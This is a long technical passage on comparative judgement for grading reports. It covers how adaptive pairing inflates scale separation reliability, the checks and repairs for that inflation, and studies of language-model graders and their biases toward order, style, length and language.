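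The saving also disappears if the supervisor has a whole new batch to grade. Each comparison with a reference item helps to score only one new report, while a comparison between two new reports helps to score both. For 100 reports, 13 reference comparisons per report add up to 1,300, but 20 random comparisons per report add up to only 1,000, because each one counts for two reports. Creating the reference set takes more comparisons still. In a trial with real examiners, Verhavert and colleagues used about 2,400 to score the 160 economics essays from which they drew their reference sets. The method makes more sense for reports that arrive one at a time. Placing a 101st report would take about 13 comparisons instead of 20, and the reference reports would keep the scale the same from month to month.

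The examiners' trial also showed a problem with stopping at a target reliability. Ten examiners placed 20 of the essays back on the scale, using four versions of the reference set. To reach the target of 0.70 or the limit of ten comparisons per essay, they needed 76 comparisons in total with the least reliable version and 105 with the most reliable. Verhavert and colleagues suggest that the examiners were tired by the last session or found its pairs too close. A simpler explanation, from the reliability formula, is that the target was easier to reach with the least reliable version. Its scores were more spread out (2.75 logits against 2.13), so a reliability of 0.70 allowed a standard error of 1.5 logits, compared with 1.2 for the most reliable version, and its scores were less accurate as a result.

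### Stopping when a score is precise enough

A target for the standard error does not become easier to meet when the scores spread out. Gürel, Şahin and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule in *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement*, using the pairing method from Crompvoets and colleagues. The software stops choosing pairs for an item once that item's standard error falls to the target. The simulations covered 250, 500 and 1,000 items with a true spread of 1 logit, and the number of items made almost no difference.

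| Target standard error | Minimum comparisons per item, all pairs even | Comparisons per item in the simulation | True reliability | Planning rule, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 25 | 30 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 0.35 | 33 | 39 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.30 | 44 | 52 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Gürel and colleagues did not simulate random pairs, but the last column roughly estimates how they would have done with the same number of comparisons. The difference is only 0.01 to 0.02, or slightly more if we allow for the rule's tendency to overestimate. This design's main benefit is that every item gets a reasonably precise score, even at the extremes, which helps if the supervisor is looking for the best ten reports.

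They also tried the rule on 50 essays by school pupils learning English, with a target of 0.40 and a limit of 40 comparisons per essay. Four of the researchers made 754 comparisons, so each essay was compared about 30 times. This took almost 34 hours, or 40 minutes per essay. The SSR was 0.89, but this time there were no true scores to check it against. The correlation with experts' rubric scores was 0.71 or 0.73, depending on the rubric.

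Four of the strongest essays reached the limit without meeting the target. A shortage of close opponents near the top is a more likely reason than the one Gürel and colleagues suggest, which is that graders found it harder to choose between strong essays. Graders may have found it harder, but that would not explain the larger standard errors, because closely matched pairs make standard errors smaller under the Bradley–Terry model.

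### What close pairs cost the graders

De Vrindt and colleagues cite studies in which graders found pairs of similar quality harder to compare and took longer over them. Simulations that count only the number of comparisons therefore overstate how much time adaptive pairing saves. If it cuts the number of comparisons by 15%, it saves no time once each comparison takes 18% longer, which is 37 extra seconds for a comparison that normally takes 3.5 minutes.

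Close pairs also make it harder to identify a poor grader. Random pairs include easy comparisons, and an expert who keeps choosing the weaker report in those soon stands out. When the two reports are nearly equal, either choice is plausible. Verhavert and colleagues could not use the standard check for inconsistent graders in their adaptive sessions, because some examiners got harder pairs than others. With only five experts, the supervisor could mix in some pairs with an obvious winner as a check, though these comparisons would add little to the scores.

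## How adaptive pairing inflates reliability, and how to check

Adaptive pairing can raise the scale separation reliability (SSR) without making the scores more accurate. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed this by simulating exercises in which every judgement was random. The resulting scores were all error, so their true reliability was zero. With adaptive pairing, the SSR could still exceed 0.8, the level that Kinnear and colleagues later recommended as a sign of acceptable agreement between graders.

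That cast doubt on the SSRs of 0.95 and 0.97 from the first large adaptive trials. Real graders don't choose at random, so the scores from those trials may still have been good, but nobody could tell how good from the SSR alone.

### Twelve coin tosses

Suppose the supervisor's software pairs eight equally good reports in a three-round Swiss tournament, and her experts settle every comparison by tossing a coin. The first round leaves four winners and four losers. Each later round pairs reports with equal numbers of wins, so after the second round two reports have two wins, four have one and two have none. After the third, however the coins fall, one report always has three wins, three have two, three have one and one has none.

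Random pairing would produce the same split on average, but with different opponents. In the Swiss tournament, the unbeaten report has beaten other lucky reports, and its three opponents finish with an average of 1.5 wins each, compared with one win each under random pairing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win raises a report's score more when the opponent has itself done well, so the Swiss winner gets a higher score for the same three wins.

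Here is one way the tosses could fall:

| Round | Results (winner first) |
|---|---|
| 1 | A–B, C–D, E–F, G–H |
| 2 | A–C, E–G, B–D, F–H |
| 3 | A–E, B–G, C–F, D–H |

With sirt's default penalty, A scores 3.3 logits; B, C and E score 1.1; D, F and G score −1.1; and H scores −3.3. These scores imply odds of 9 to 1 that A beats B, that B beats D and that D beats H. Multiplying these gives odds of 729 to 1 that A beats H, although the two reports are equally good and were never compared.

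This outcome is unusual because no report lost to one with fewer wins, and most sets of tosses would spread the scores less. But if each report had faced an even mix of the other seven, the same win totals would have given scores between 2.2 and −2.2, with a standard deviation of 1.3 logits instead of 2.0.

After three rounds, the standard errors are so large that the SSR is still about 0.1. They fall quickly in further rounds because the software keeps choosing pairs that look close. With 20 comparisons per report between evenly matched opponents, the mean squared error is 0.2. Coin tosses on random pairs would also give the scores a variance of about 0.2, so the SSR would be close to zero. But under adaptive pairing, if chance alone spreads the scores to a standard deviation of just 1 logit, the SSR reaches (1 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.8.

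More comparisons would normally correct a score that is too high because of lucky early wins. The report would be compared with average reports and lose half the time, and its score would fall. Adaptive software rarely makes those comparisons. It pairs the report with other high scorers, and winning half of those comparisons is consistent with a high score. Verhavert and colleagues quote Bramley's statement that adaptivity "capitalizes on chance", and explain that it makes contradictory results less likely to appear.

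Adaptive pairing inflates reliability by making lists of pairs and winners with extreme scores more likely. Hamilton and Tawn show that a given list produces the same scores whether the software chose the pairs at random or adaptively, so the supervisor can't detect the inflation by checking the calculation. They compare this to a familiar effect of stopping rules. The share of heads averages 50% when someone tosses a fair coin a fixed number of times, but 69% when they stop at the first head, even though the formula is the same.

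### The same essays, paired both ways

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for the same inflation in real judgements. They ran an adaptive and a random exercise on the same 150 GCSE English essays, and Benton and Gallacher later compared both exercises with marking. Each essay appeared in about 14 comparisons in the adaptive exercise and 13 in the random one.

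The researchers had the examiners from the adaptive exercise also judge 20 of the same essays in an all-play-all set, in which every essay is compared with every other. This produced scores that did not depend on adaptive pairing, and comparing them with the adaptive scores for those 20 essays showed how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. The all-play-all set was slightly incomplete, partly because the researchers excluded an examiner who had averaged one second per comparison.

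The adaptive exercise had an SSR of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after correction for the stretching. The random exercise had an SSR of 0.72. (These are the final figures. The conference version gave 0.82 and 0.70 for the last two.)

Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the data and reported that the published adaptive scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 logits, against 1.77 for the random ones. Pooling all the comparisons, about 31 per essay, gave a standard deviation of 1.52 and a lower SSR than the adaptive comparisons alone. Doubling the number of comparisons should have made the scores more reliable, so the adaptive SSR must have been too high.

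Even the corrected figure of 0.84 is well above 0.72. Under the planning rule for random pairs, that increase in reliability would take about twice as many comparisons. If the corrected figure is right, adaptive pairing needed about half as many comparisons as random pairing would have needed to reach the same reliability, which is roughly the saving Pollitt hoped for.

Random error weakens a correlation in proportion to the square root of reliability. If the adaptive scores really had a reliability of 0.84 and the random scores 0.72, the adaptive scores should have had correlations with outside measures about 8% higher. Vitello and Bramley compared both sets of scores with the marks that the senior examiner for the exam paper had given to the same essays and to a different essay. The random scores had slightly higher correlations. That difference is too small to prove that random pairing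 was better, and since separate groups of examiners did the two exercises, one group may have judged better than the other. The study is much stronger evidence that the adaptive SSR was inflated than it is about which method produced better scores.

Stretching matters less if the supervisor only needs a ranking, because tripling every score leaves the order unchanged. Verhavert and colleagues make this point, but warn that an inflated SSR can still make people trust a ranking too much. If she uses the scores, stretching can greatly change her decisions. Suppose she rejects every report that scores more than 2 logits below average. She would reject about 9 reports in 100 if the standard deviation were 1.5 logits, but about 33 if stretching raised it to 4.65.

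### When two teams judge the same work

A more direct test is to have two separate teams judge the same items and see whether their scores agree. Kimbell describes a test of this kind that Digital Assess, which ran the e-scape software at the time, did with the International Baccalaureate, which runs school exams in many countries. Two teams ranked the same essays from the Theory of Knowledge course. The SSR was 0.95, but the correlation between the teams' rankings was only 0.64.

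If 95% of the variation in each team's scores had been reproducible by the other team, the correlation between the two sets of scores should have been about 0.95. It was 0.64, so 36% of the variation was not reproducible, about seven times the 5% that the SSR implied.

Adaptive pairing may not explain all of that. Theory of Knowledge essays discuss how people come to know things, and the two teams may have valued different qualities in them. The SSR can miss such differences with random pairs too, as it did for the novice graders, who had an SSR of 0.76 but a split-halves reliability of 0.26. To separate the two causes, the company would have needed two more teams to judge the same essays in random pairs.

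Kimbell also cites two mathematics studies that used the same software and found much better agreement between teams, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87. The 0.87 comes from *Assessing mathematical problem solving using comparative judgement*, by Jones, Swan and Pollitt. Their two teams, of 12 and 11 mathematics education professionals, judged 18 scripts from GCSE exams, with SSRs of 0.80 and 0.93. The same teams then judged 18 scripts from open-ended problem-solving tasks, with SSRs of 0.85 and 0.93 and a correlation between teams of 0.84.

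But this barely tested adaptive pairing. Eighteen scripts make only 153 possible pairs, and each team made about 150 judgements on the exam scripts, so the software had little chance to avoid pairing strong scripts with weak ones. Jones and colleagues say that adaptivity makes little difference with so few scripts. They had also chosen exam scripts with grades from A* to D, so the differences were easier to see than in an ordinary batch.

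The other mathematics study is more relevant because it was larger, with 194 undergraduates who took a calculus test and then judged one another's answers in two random groups. The correlation of 0.86 suggests that adaptive scores can be reliable when graders broadly agree about what makes an answer good. A supervisor can't assume that graders will agree about long safety reports, so she would need to test her own.

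### Pollitt's reply and the company's repair

Pollitt replied to Bramley in 2015 that the simulations did not represent real exercises, according to Hamilton and Tawn's summary. He had a point, since graders who choose at random are the worst possible case, and the SSR has less room to rise when the items truly differ widely.

Pollitt ran his own simulations, using the spread of quality from earlier adaptive exercises as a realistic value. Bramley objected that this was circular, because he was arguing that adaptive pairing had inflated those spreads. The GCSE essays support his objection. Anyone who took 4.65 logits as their true spread would conclude that an SSR of 0.97 was about right, since essays that far apart are easy to rank. But the spread estimated from the pooled comparisons was only about a third of that.

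Digital Assess had seen the problem in its own test and looked for a fix. Kimbell reports the resulting work by Rangel-Smith and Lynch (2018), who simulated exercises with 100 items and 40 rounds of judging. They varied the true spread of the items and the gap the software left between the two items in a pair, and ran each combination 40 times.

The SSR was too high in the first ten rounds whatever the settings, because the provisional scores were too uncertain to guide the pairing. Adaptive pairing also inflated the SSR when the items had a narrow spread, as they do when graders are inexperienced and judge inconsistently. Random pairing had less bias but needed more rounds. With a wide spread, adaptive pairing could reach a given true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

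That saving depends on graders almost never disagreeing. Rangel-Smith and Lynch used a spread of 6.6 logits to represent experts. With that spread, two random items would typically be more than 6 logits apart, so the better one would win more than 99% of the time. Kimbell says Bramley considered 1.9 logits realistic, a spread that Rangel-Smith and Lynch class as medium.

To reduce this inflation, Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 logits between paired items, instead of the original 0.67. They also advised against trusting the SSR before round 15 with a gap of 1.5, or before round 12 with a gap of 2.5. For 100 reports, 15 rounds means at least 750 comparisons.

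Kimbell reports that when he discussed this with Bramley twice in 2020, Bramley thought a gap of 1.5 was sensible and agreed that removing the inflation would take 15 rounds and getting an SSR above 0.9 would take 20. But Bramley also asked "is adaptivity worth it?", since random pairing produces a secure result with somewhat more judging. Kimbell, whose university developed the method, answers that adaptivity is a matter of degree and that software can keep some of its benefit while limiting the harm.

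The exam-services company RM has since bought the software and adopted the recommendations. In RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, the company credits Bramley's critique with improving the product and tells users the results are now "both efficient and genuinely reliable".

### How much efficiency survives

The planning rule gives a rough numerical answer to Bramley's question. The table assumes a true spread of 1.9 logits, a target reliability of 0.90, and pairs whose true gap matches the intended gap.

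| Pairing | Information per comparison | Comparisons per item | Total for 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.67 logits (original) | 0.22 | 11 | about 560 |
| Gap of 1.5 logits | 0.15 | 17 | about 840 |
| Random pairs | 0.12 | 20 | about 1,000 |
| Gap of 2.5 logits | 0.07 | 36 | about 1,780 |

At a gap of 1.5 logits, the supervisor still needs about 17% fewer comparisons with the repair than with random pairs. For 100 reports, that saves about 160 comparisons, or between nine and ten hours at 3.5 minutes each. At a gap of 2.5 logits, the supervisor would need nearly 80% more comparisons than with random pairs, because every pair is very uneven, while random pairs include some close ones by chance.

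Real savings will probably be smaller than 17%. The recommended gap is a minimum, so many pairs will be further apart, and the early rounds happen before the software has estimated which reports are similar.

The reported simulations fit this estimate. With a spread of 1.9 logits and a gap of 1.5, Kimbell gives SSRs of 0.87 after 12 rounds, 0.89 after 15 and just over 0.9 after 20. The planning rule predicts true reliabilities of 0.87, 0.89 and 0.91 for pairs exactly 1.5 logits apart, so the repaired SSR seems about right. For random pairs, the rule predicts 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90. Without the inflation, adaptive pairing raises reliability by only about 0.02 for the same number of comparisons, about the same gain as in the simulations with real essay scores.

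A supervisor grading tens of thousands of items might want even that saving. For 100 reports, random pairing with 160 more comparisons is easier to defend than adaptive pairing with an SSR that needs a separate investigation.

### Repairing the scores afterwards

Hamilton and Tawn, by contrast, argue that adaptive pairing is more efficient and that people avoid it mainly because they can't measure its reliability. No More Marking, for instance, stopped work on its own adaptive system. Hamilton and Tawn try to correct the scores after the judging instead of widening the gap between items.

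The default penalty in sirt is poorly suited to this job. It pulls an item's score towards the middle more strongly the further its share of wins is from half, but adaptive pairing keeps most shares close to half. Suppose a strong report wins 12 of its 20 comparisons against other strong reports. The default penalty subtracts only 0.06 of a win, so the report's score barely changes.

Their preferred penalty uses the report's estimated chance of beating each other report in the set. It has the same effect as adding a tiny extra win and an equally tiny extra loss between every pair, including pairs that never met. Each report receives α extra wins and α extra losses in total, where α is the penalty's strength. If the strong report would beat 90% of the others on average, an α of 0.3 subtracts 0.24 of a win, four times as much as the default. The penalty therefore acts on the long chains of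 untested gaps that adaptive pairing creates.

They tried this penalty and three others on the GCSE essays. The best available estimate of the true spread comes from the pooled comparisons and ranges from 1.24 to 1.45 logits, depending on the penalty.

| Method | Adaptive (logits) | Random (logits) | All comparisons (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally published | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Firth's penalty, based on the information in the comparisons | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
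| sirt's default penalty | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary average item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| All-pairs penalty, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| All-pairs penalty, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Every figure in the table is a standard deviation. The choice of penalty hardly matters for the pooled data, but it changes the spread of the adaptive scores by a factor of nearly three. Only the all-pairs penalty with α at 0.5 brings the adaptive scores into the expected range. But that setting shrinks the random scores too much, so it is not a safe default for every exercise.

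The all-pairs penalty also brought the adaptive scores closest to the pooled scores for the 20 essays in the all-play-all set, which had about 45 comparisons each in the pooled data. This is encouraging, but it rests on one set of essays, and the supervisor would not normally have pooled data for choosing α.

Their other method, a bootstrap, estimates the bias by simulation instead of relying on a well-chosen penalty:

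1. Fit scores to the real results.
2. Treat those scores as true and simulate the whole exercise again, keeping the first-round pairs and letting the pairing software choose the rest from the simulated results.
3. Fit scores to the simulated results.
4. Repeat the simulation many times and average each item's simulated scores.
5. Subtract the item's original score from that average to estimate its bias, and subtract the bias from the original score.

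If report 37 has a fitted score of 2.0 and its simulated scores average 2.6, the procedure has a bias of 0.6 at that point on the scale. Subtracting that bias gives a corrected score of 1.4.

Hamilton and Tawn tested the bootstrap on simulated exercises with 100 items and 20 comparisons per item, repeated 40 times. Under Swiss pairing, it cut the bias to nearly zero and greatly reduced the typical error. It worked with quality distributions of three different shapes and with every penalty they used for the first fit. It added little when the pairs were random. The variation in each score across the bootstrap simulations also gives a confidence interval that does not rely on the model's standard errors.

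The bootstrap requires the exact pairing rule, so it is hard to use when a company keeps its algorithm private. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to the GCSE essays for that reason, and so far it has worked only with simulated graders who follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. It can't correct for an expert who rejects every report with bullet points, because the simulated graders have no such habits. If the pairing rule is unavailable, Hamilton and Tawn tentatively suggest the all-pairs penalty with α at 0.5.

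Verhavert and colleagues tested another repair, which pairs each new item only with reference items whose scores are already fixed. Fixed scores can't drift apart as judging goes on, but if they are already stretched, the new items' scores will be stretched too. The scores of the 20 economics essays in the trial originally had a standard deviation of 2.15 logits. When the essays were compared with the most reliable version of the reference set, the standard deviation was about 2.2. With the least reliable version, it was between 3.0 and 3.4.

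### Checking an adaptive exercise

The easiest check takes no expert time. Before grading starts, the supervisor can have the software run a full exercise of the planned size with a coin toss in place of every judgement. The SSR should be close to zero, and anything well above that is inflation. The software must choose each new pair from the coin tosses so far. Shuffling the winners in a finished record would not work, because the pairs would no longer depend on the results, and that dependence causes the inflation.

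Subtracting the coin-toss SSR from the real one would probably overcorrect, since inflation is usually smaller when the items differ. Repeating the run with simulated graders and true spreads of 1, 1.5 and 2 logits is more useful. In each run she can compare the SSR with the true reliability, which is the squared correlation between the fitted and true scores. If the two agree by the planned number of rounds, she has some reason to trust the SSR. A commercial supplier that won't reveal its pairing rule could still do these runs for her.

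During the grading, she can mix in about 100 random pairs without using their results to choose other pairs or to calculate the first set of scores. At 3.5 minutes each, they take about six hours. She then checks whether the scores predict which report won each random pair. A fitted gap of 3 logits implies that the higher-scoring report wins 95% of the time, or about 48 comparisons in 50. If adaptive pairing has stretched the scale threefold, the real gap is 1 logit and the higher-scoring report wins only about 37 in 50. A small shortfall is normal, because ordinary error also makes fitted gaps a little too wide. If an SSR of 0.90 is accurate, a fitted gap of 3 logits represents a true gap of about 2.7 on average, which means 47 wins in 50.

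After the check, she can add these comparisons to the rest and fit the scores again. They will include some of the direct comparisons between strong and weak reports that adaptive pairing leaves out. The all-play-all set for the GCSE essays did a similar job. An all-play-all set for 20 reports would take 190 comparisons, or 11 hours.

A random holdout tests the scale but uses the same graders. To learn whether other experts would agree, the supervisor needs a second team to judge the same reports in a separate exercise with its own pairing. Bramley proposed this test in 2015, and it exposed the problem in the International Baccalaureate essays. Splitting one adaptive exercise into two halves afterwards is a weaker test, because the judgements in one half help decide which reports are paired in the other. This makes the dependence between halves that Verhavert and colleagues warned about much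 stronger under adaptive pairing.

A second team roughly doubles the work if it judges all the reports, but she can pool the two teams' comparisons in the final scores. With a correlation of 0.64 between teams, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the combined scores a reliability of about 0.78. She could also give the second team only 30 of the reports, chosen at random. The correlation would then be less precise, with a standard error of about 0.07 if the true value is 0.8, but still precise enough to distinguish 0.95 from 0.64.

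Finally, she can compare the scores with a measure that is independent of the comparisons, such as the number of false figures a specialist finds in each report. If an adaptive exercise has a much higher SSR than a random one but its scores predict the independent measure no better, the extra reliability is probably not real. This check needs many reports, because a correlation based on 100 can easily be off by 0.1. It can also reveal a bias that all the graders share, such as a preference for long reports, which the other three checks would miss.

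## When a language model does the grading

Language models can grade very cheaply. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) paid $30.37 for 259,035 judgements of research papers by a small language model. At that price, the supervisor's 1,000 comparisons would cost about 12 cents. Her reports are much longer than the abstracts used in that study, but even at a hundred times the price, she would pay about $12 for work that takes her experts 58 hours.

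However, asking one language model to compare reports 37 and 52 five times gives the supervisor one opinion with some random variation, while asking five experts gives her five opinions. The Bradley–Terry model counts both as five independent results. Enough repeats would therefore produce tiny standard errors and a scale separation reliability (SSR) close to 1, even if the language model simply chose the longer report every time. Splitting its verdicts into two halves wouldn't reveal this preference, because both halves contain it. The supervisor needs a different grader to detect it.

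Model graders also react to things that should not matter, such as the order of the reports, their length and how confident they sound. Some of these errors affect comparisons more than scores, and others do the opposite.

### Rating and comparing conference papers

Huang and Zhou tested both methods on papers submitted in 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They first chose 232 papers, with up to 30 at each level of the reviewers' ten-point scale. They gave their main grader, a small 2024 OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, only each paper's title and abstract. They then measured how well its scores matched the human reviewers' average scores.

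| Method | What the model did | Rank correlation with reviewers | Average excess over reviewers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Scored each paper from 1 to 10 | 0.422 | 2.13 |
| Elo | Compared random pairs, 10 comparisons per paper | 0.410 | 0.67 |
| Group rating | Scored five papers together | 0.388 | 1.98 |
| Anchor rating | Scored each paper after seeing three similar ones with known scores | 0.369 | 2.51 |
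| Swiss tournament | Compared papers with similar records over eight rounds | 0.080 | 0.04 |

Elo is a rating system from chess. After each comparison the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. Elo uses the same kind of logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model but updates the scores one result at a time, so the scores depend partly on the order of the results. Huang and Zhou then rescaled the Elo scores so that the lowest became 1 and the highest became 10.

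Direct rating and Elo ordered the papers about equally well. The difference between their correlations was 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.127 to 0.151. But they led to very different decisions when Huang and Zhou set the pass mark at 6. Of the 140 papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, direct rating flagged 6 (4.3%) and Elo flagged 93 (66.4%). When rating directly, the model gave nearly every paper a score between 6 and 8. It gave a 7 to one paper that three reviewers had each scored 1 out of 10.

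### Ordering and placement

A grader can rank items correctly and still score them too high or too low. Suppose the supervisor's experts and a model both score five reports, and a report needs a score of 6 to pass.

| Report | Experts' score | Model's score | Model's score stretched to 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8.2 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 7.8 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7.4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| E | 2 | 7.0 | 1 |

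The model ranks the five reports perfectly but passes all of them. If the supervisor raises the pass mark to 7.6, or stretches the scores and keeps the mark at 6, her decisions match the experts'. Neither fix requires pairwise comparisons. But stretching always gives the lowest report a 1, even when every report in the batch is excellent.

Huang and Zhou suspected that Elo's advantage came from placement too. They repeated three of the methods on all 11,513 scored submissions, averaging three direct ratings and making 25 Elo comparisons per paper. Reviewers had scored 59.5% of the non-withdrawn papers below 6. Huang and Zhou set each method's cut-off to reject as close to that share as possible and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

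| Method | Model calls per paper | Rank correlation | Below-6 papers flagged at a cut-off of 6 | Kappa at a cut-off of 6 | Kappa at a matched cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 3 | 0.204 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Elo | 12.5 | 0.142 | 61.4% | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| Swiss tournament | 7 | 0.113 | 80.6% | 0.061 | 0.078 |

With matched cut-offs, direct rating made better decisions than Elo and used 24% as many calls. Its lead in kappa was small but statistically significant. The Swiss tournament's 80.6% is high only because it rejected most papers, including three-quarters of those that reviewers had scored 6 or above.

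None of these methods could replace reviewers. Direct rating with its matched cut-off was right 57.7% of the time, while rejecting every paper would have been right 59.5% of the time. The correlations were lower than before because most papers in the full set were of middling quality, which made them harder to tell apart. A single human reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.445 with the average of the other reviewers' scores.

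The matched cut-off also required knowing the true reject rate. The supervisor would have to estimate it, for instance by having her experts grade 30 randomly chosen reports and setting the model's pass mark so that its verdicts match theirs as often as possible. This estimate would be rough, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points if 40% of the reports fail.

### What repeats can and cannot fix

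Huang and Zhou also compared the two methods on the 232 papers using five calls per paper for each. Averaging five direct ratings raised the correlation with reviewers from 0.396 to 0.482, while Elo reached 0.410. (The 0.422 in the first table came from a separate run.) Averaging helps because it removes some of the variation in the model's ratings between runs. The logic of the Spearman–Brown formula implies that even unlimited repeats would only raise the correlation to about 0.51, because averaging doesn't remove errors the model makes consistently.

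Averaging repeated ratings did not improve placement. At a cut-off of 6, kappa stayed at about 0.05 however many ratings Huang and Zhou averaged, because the average of several inflated scores is still inflated.

The test may slightly understate how well comparison works. It used ten comparisons per paper, half the usual recommendation, and Huang and Zhou acknowledge that a Bradley–Terry fit would have been a stronger way to compute the scores. More comparisons probably wouldn't have changed the result much, since on the full set of papers, going from 15 to 25 per paper raised the correlation only from 0.132 to 0.142.

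The Swiss tournament's failure is harder to explain. Close pairs are a more likely cause than coarse scores, because a weak grader does little better than chance when choosing between similar papers. Huang and Zhou scored papers by their wins, ties and losses, which allows at most 17 different scores after eight rounds. But direct rating used only five different scores on the 232 papers and still reached 0.422, so coarseness can't be the main cause there. A Bradley–Terry fit would have accounted for each opponent's strength, but with a risk of the inflation that adaptive pairing causes.

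These results don't establish that scoring is better for every model or purpose. With Llama 3.3-70B, no method had a correlation above 0.14, and with GPT-oss-120B, group rating did best at 0.338. Elo also predicted citations better than direct rating did, with a correlation of 0.308 against 0.238 among 126 papers. The newer models in *JudgmentBench* ordered legal answers better by comparing them than by using rubrics. GPT-4o-mini is far behind the best models of late 2026, so its correlations are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve, but the difference between ordering and placement applies to any model.

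### Essays, where comparison did better

The best case for comparison comes from school and language-test essays. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, tested five language models on essays that people had already scored. Their method has four steps:

1. The model compares 5,000 random pairs of essays, each in both orders.
2. Other software turns each essay into a list of numbers that represents its text.
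3. A small neural network learns to compute a score from each list, so that the gaps between scores predict the model's choices. It uses the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model.
4. The researchers stretch the scores to fill the range in the rubric.

They compared this with asking the model for one overall score, and with a more elaborate method that scores several traits separately and combines the scores. The table gives agreement with human scores for three of the models, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

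| Model and essays | One overall score | Trait scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school essays | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.653 |
| GPT-4o, English-test essays | 0.238 | 0.532 | 0.645 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school essays | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English-test essays | 0.021 | 0.356 | 0.633 |
| Mistral-7B, school essays | 0.429 | 0.511 | 0.617 |
| Mistral-7B, English-test essays | 0.133 | 0.594 | 0.536 |

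Pairwise comparison beat trait scoring in every case except Mistral-7B on the English-test essays, where reversing the order of the two essays changed about half of the model's verdicts.

Some of comparison's lead over single overall scores may again come from placement. Kappa can be low when scores are in the wrong place on the scale, even if their order is reasonable, as it was for direct rating of the ICLR papers. Shibata and Miyamura stretched the comparison scores to fill the scale but used the overall scores as the model gave them. The trait method rescales its own scores, so placement is less likely to explain comparison's lead over it. Comparison also used several times as many calls as asking for one score. A fairer test would stretch the overall scores too and use the same number of calls for each method.

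Once trained, the neural network can also score a new essay from its text alone. When Shibata and Miyamura trained it on 90% of the school essays and scored the rest without comparing them, agreement was 0.629, practically the same as the 0.630 with comparisons. The supervisor could place her 101st report this way with almost no extra work. But the network may have learned features that only correlate with quality in the first hundred reports, so she would still want to compare a few of the new ones.

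### Style that changes the verdict

Comparison can make a model grader more sensitive to style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two chatbot answers a model grader preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. When comparing the answers, the grader switched to the rewritten one about 35% of the time. When it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, its preference reversed only about 9% of the time. The gap was similar for all four graders, although the largest model was more than twenty times the size of the smallest.

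Style probably matters most when two answers differ in little else. In a second test, the grader was supposed to judge only whether answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them. The models gave the two answers identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. In comparisons, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the instructions allowed ties, and they tended to choose the more confident, elaborate or flattering answer.

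A grader that gives most answers the same score may be unaffected by distractions only because it is insensitive to most differences between answers. Tripathi and colleagues' third test counts against that explanation. They wrote answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions and made them sound more confident. Comparisons became much less accurate, mainly for answers that broke only one or two instructions, while scores remained about as accurate. But formatting instructions are well suited to scoring because anyone can check them one by one. The supervisor can expect similar protection for a rubric line such as "states the maximum safe pressure", but not necessarily for "shows good judgement".

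The language an answer is written in can also distract a model from whether it is correct. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most models leaned towards the English answer whether or not it was correct. If some of the supervisor's reports are in German, she should have all the reports in one language before a model compares them, translating where necessary.

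### Scores that depend on the instructions

Scoring is sensitive to how the rubric is written. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the answers the same and changed only the scoring instructions. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% to 20%. The scores that changed usually moved by only about one point on average. Smaller models were often less stable, and reversing the levels changed up to 46% of one model's scores.

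Adding a reference answer worth 5 points changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores. Some of those changes may be improvements, since earlier research found that reference answers make a model's scoring more accurate. But scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. Li and colleagues began their study after they added one example of a 4-point answer to a prompt for grading financial advice and saw the scores of unrelated answers change.

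A rubric is meant to keep the standard fixed from month to month, but with a model grader it does so only if the supervisor also keeps the exact prompt wording and model version the same. If she changes either, she can rescore 20 old reports and measure how much the scores have shifted.

### Order and cycles

The order in which a model sees two items can change which one it prefers. When Shibata and Miyamura swapped the essays in a pair, GPT-4o changed its verdict in 10% of cases for school essays and 17% for English-test essays. Mistral-7B did so in 43% and 51%. Order can also affect the scores when a model rates several items together. In Huang and Zhou's group rating, papers near the top of the list tended to get higher scores even after the researchers had randomized the order.

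A model can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent such a cycle. In a public collection of chatbot answers, Tripathi and colleagues found such cycles in 10.8% of cases when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the judge and 7.6% when a 70-billion-parameter one was.

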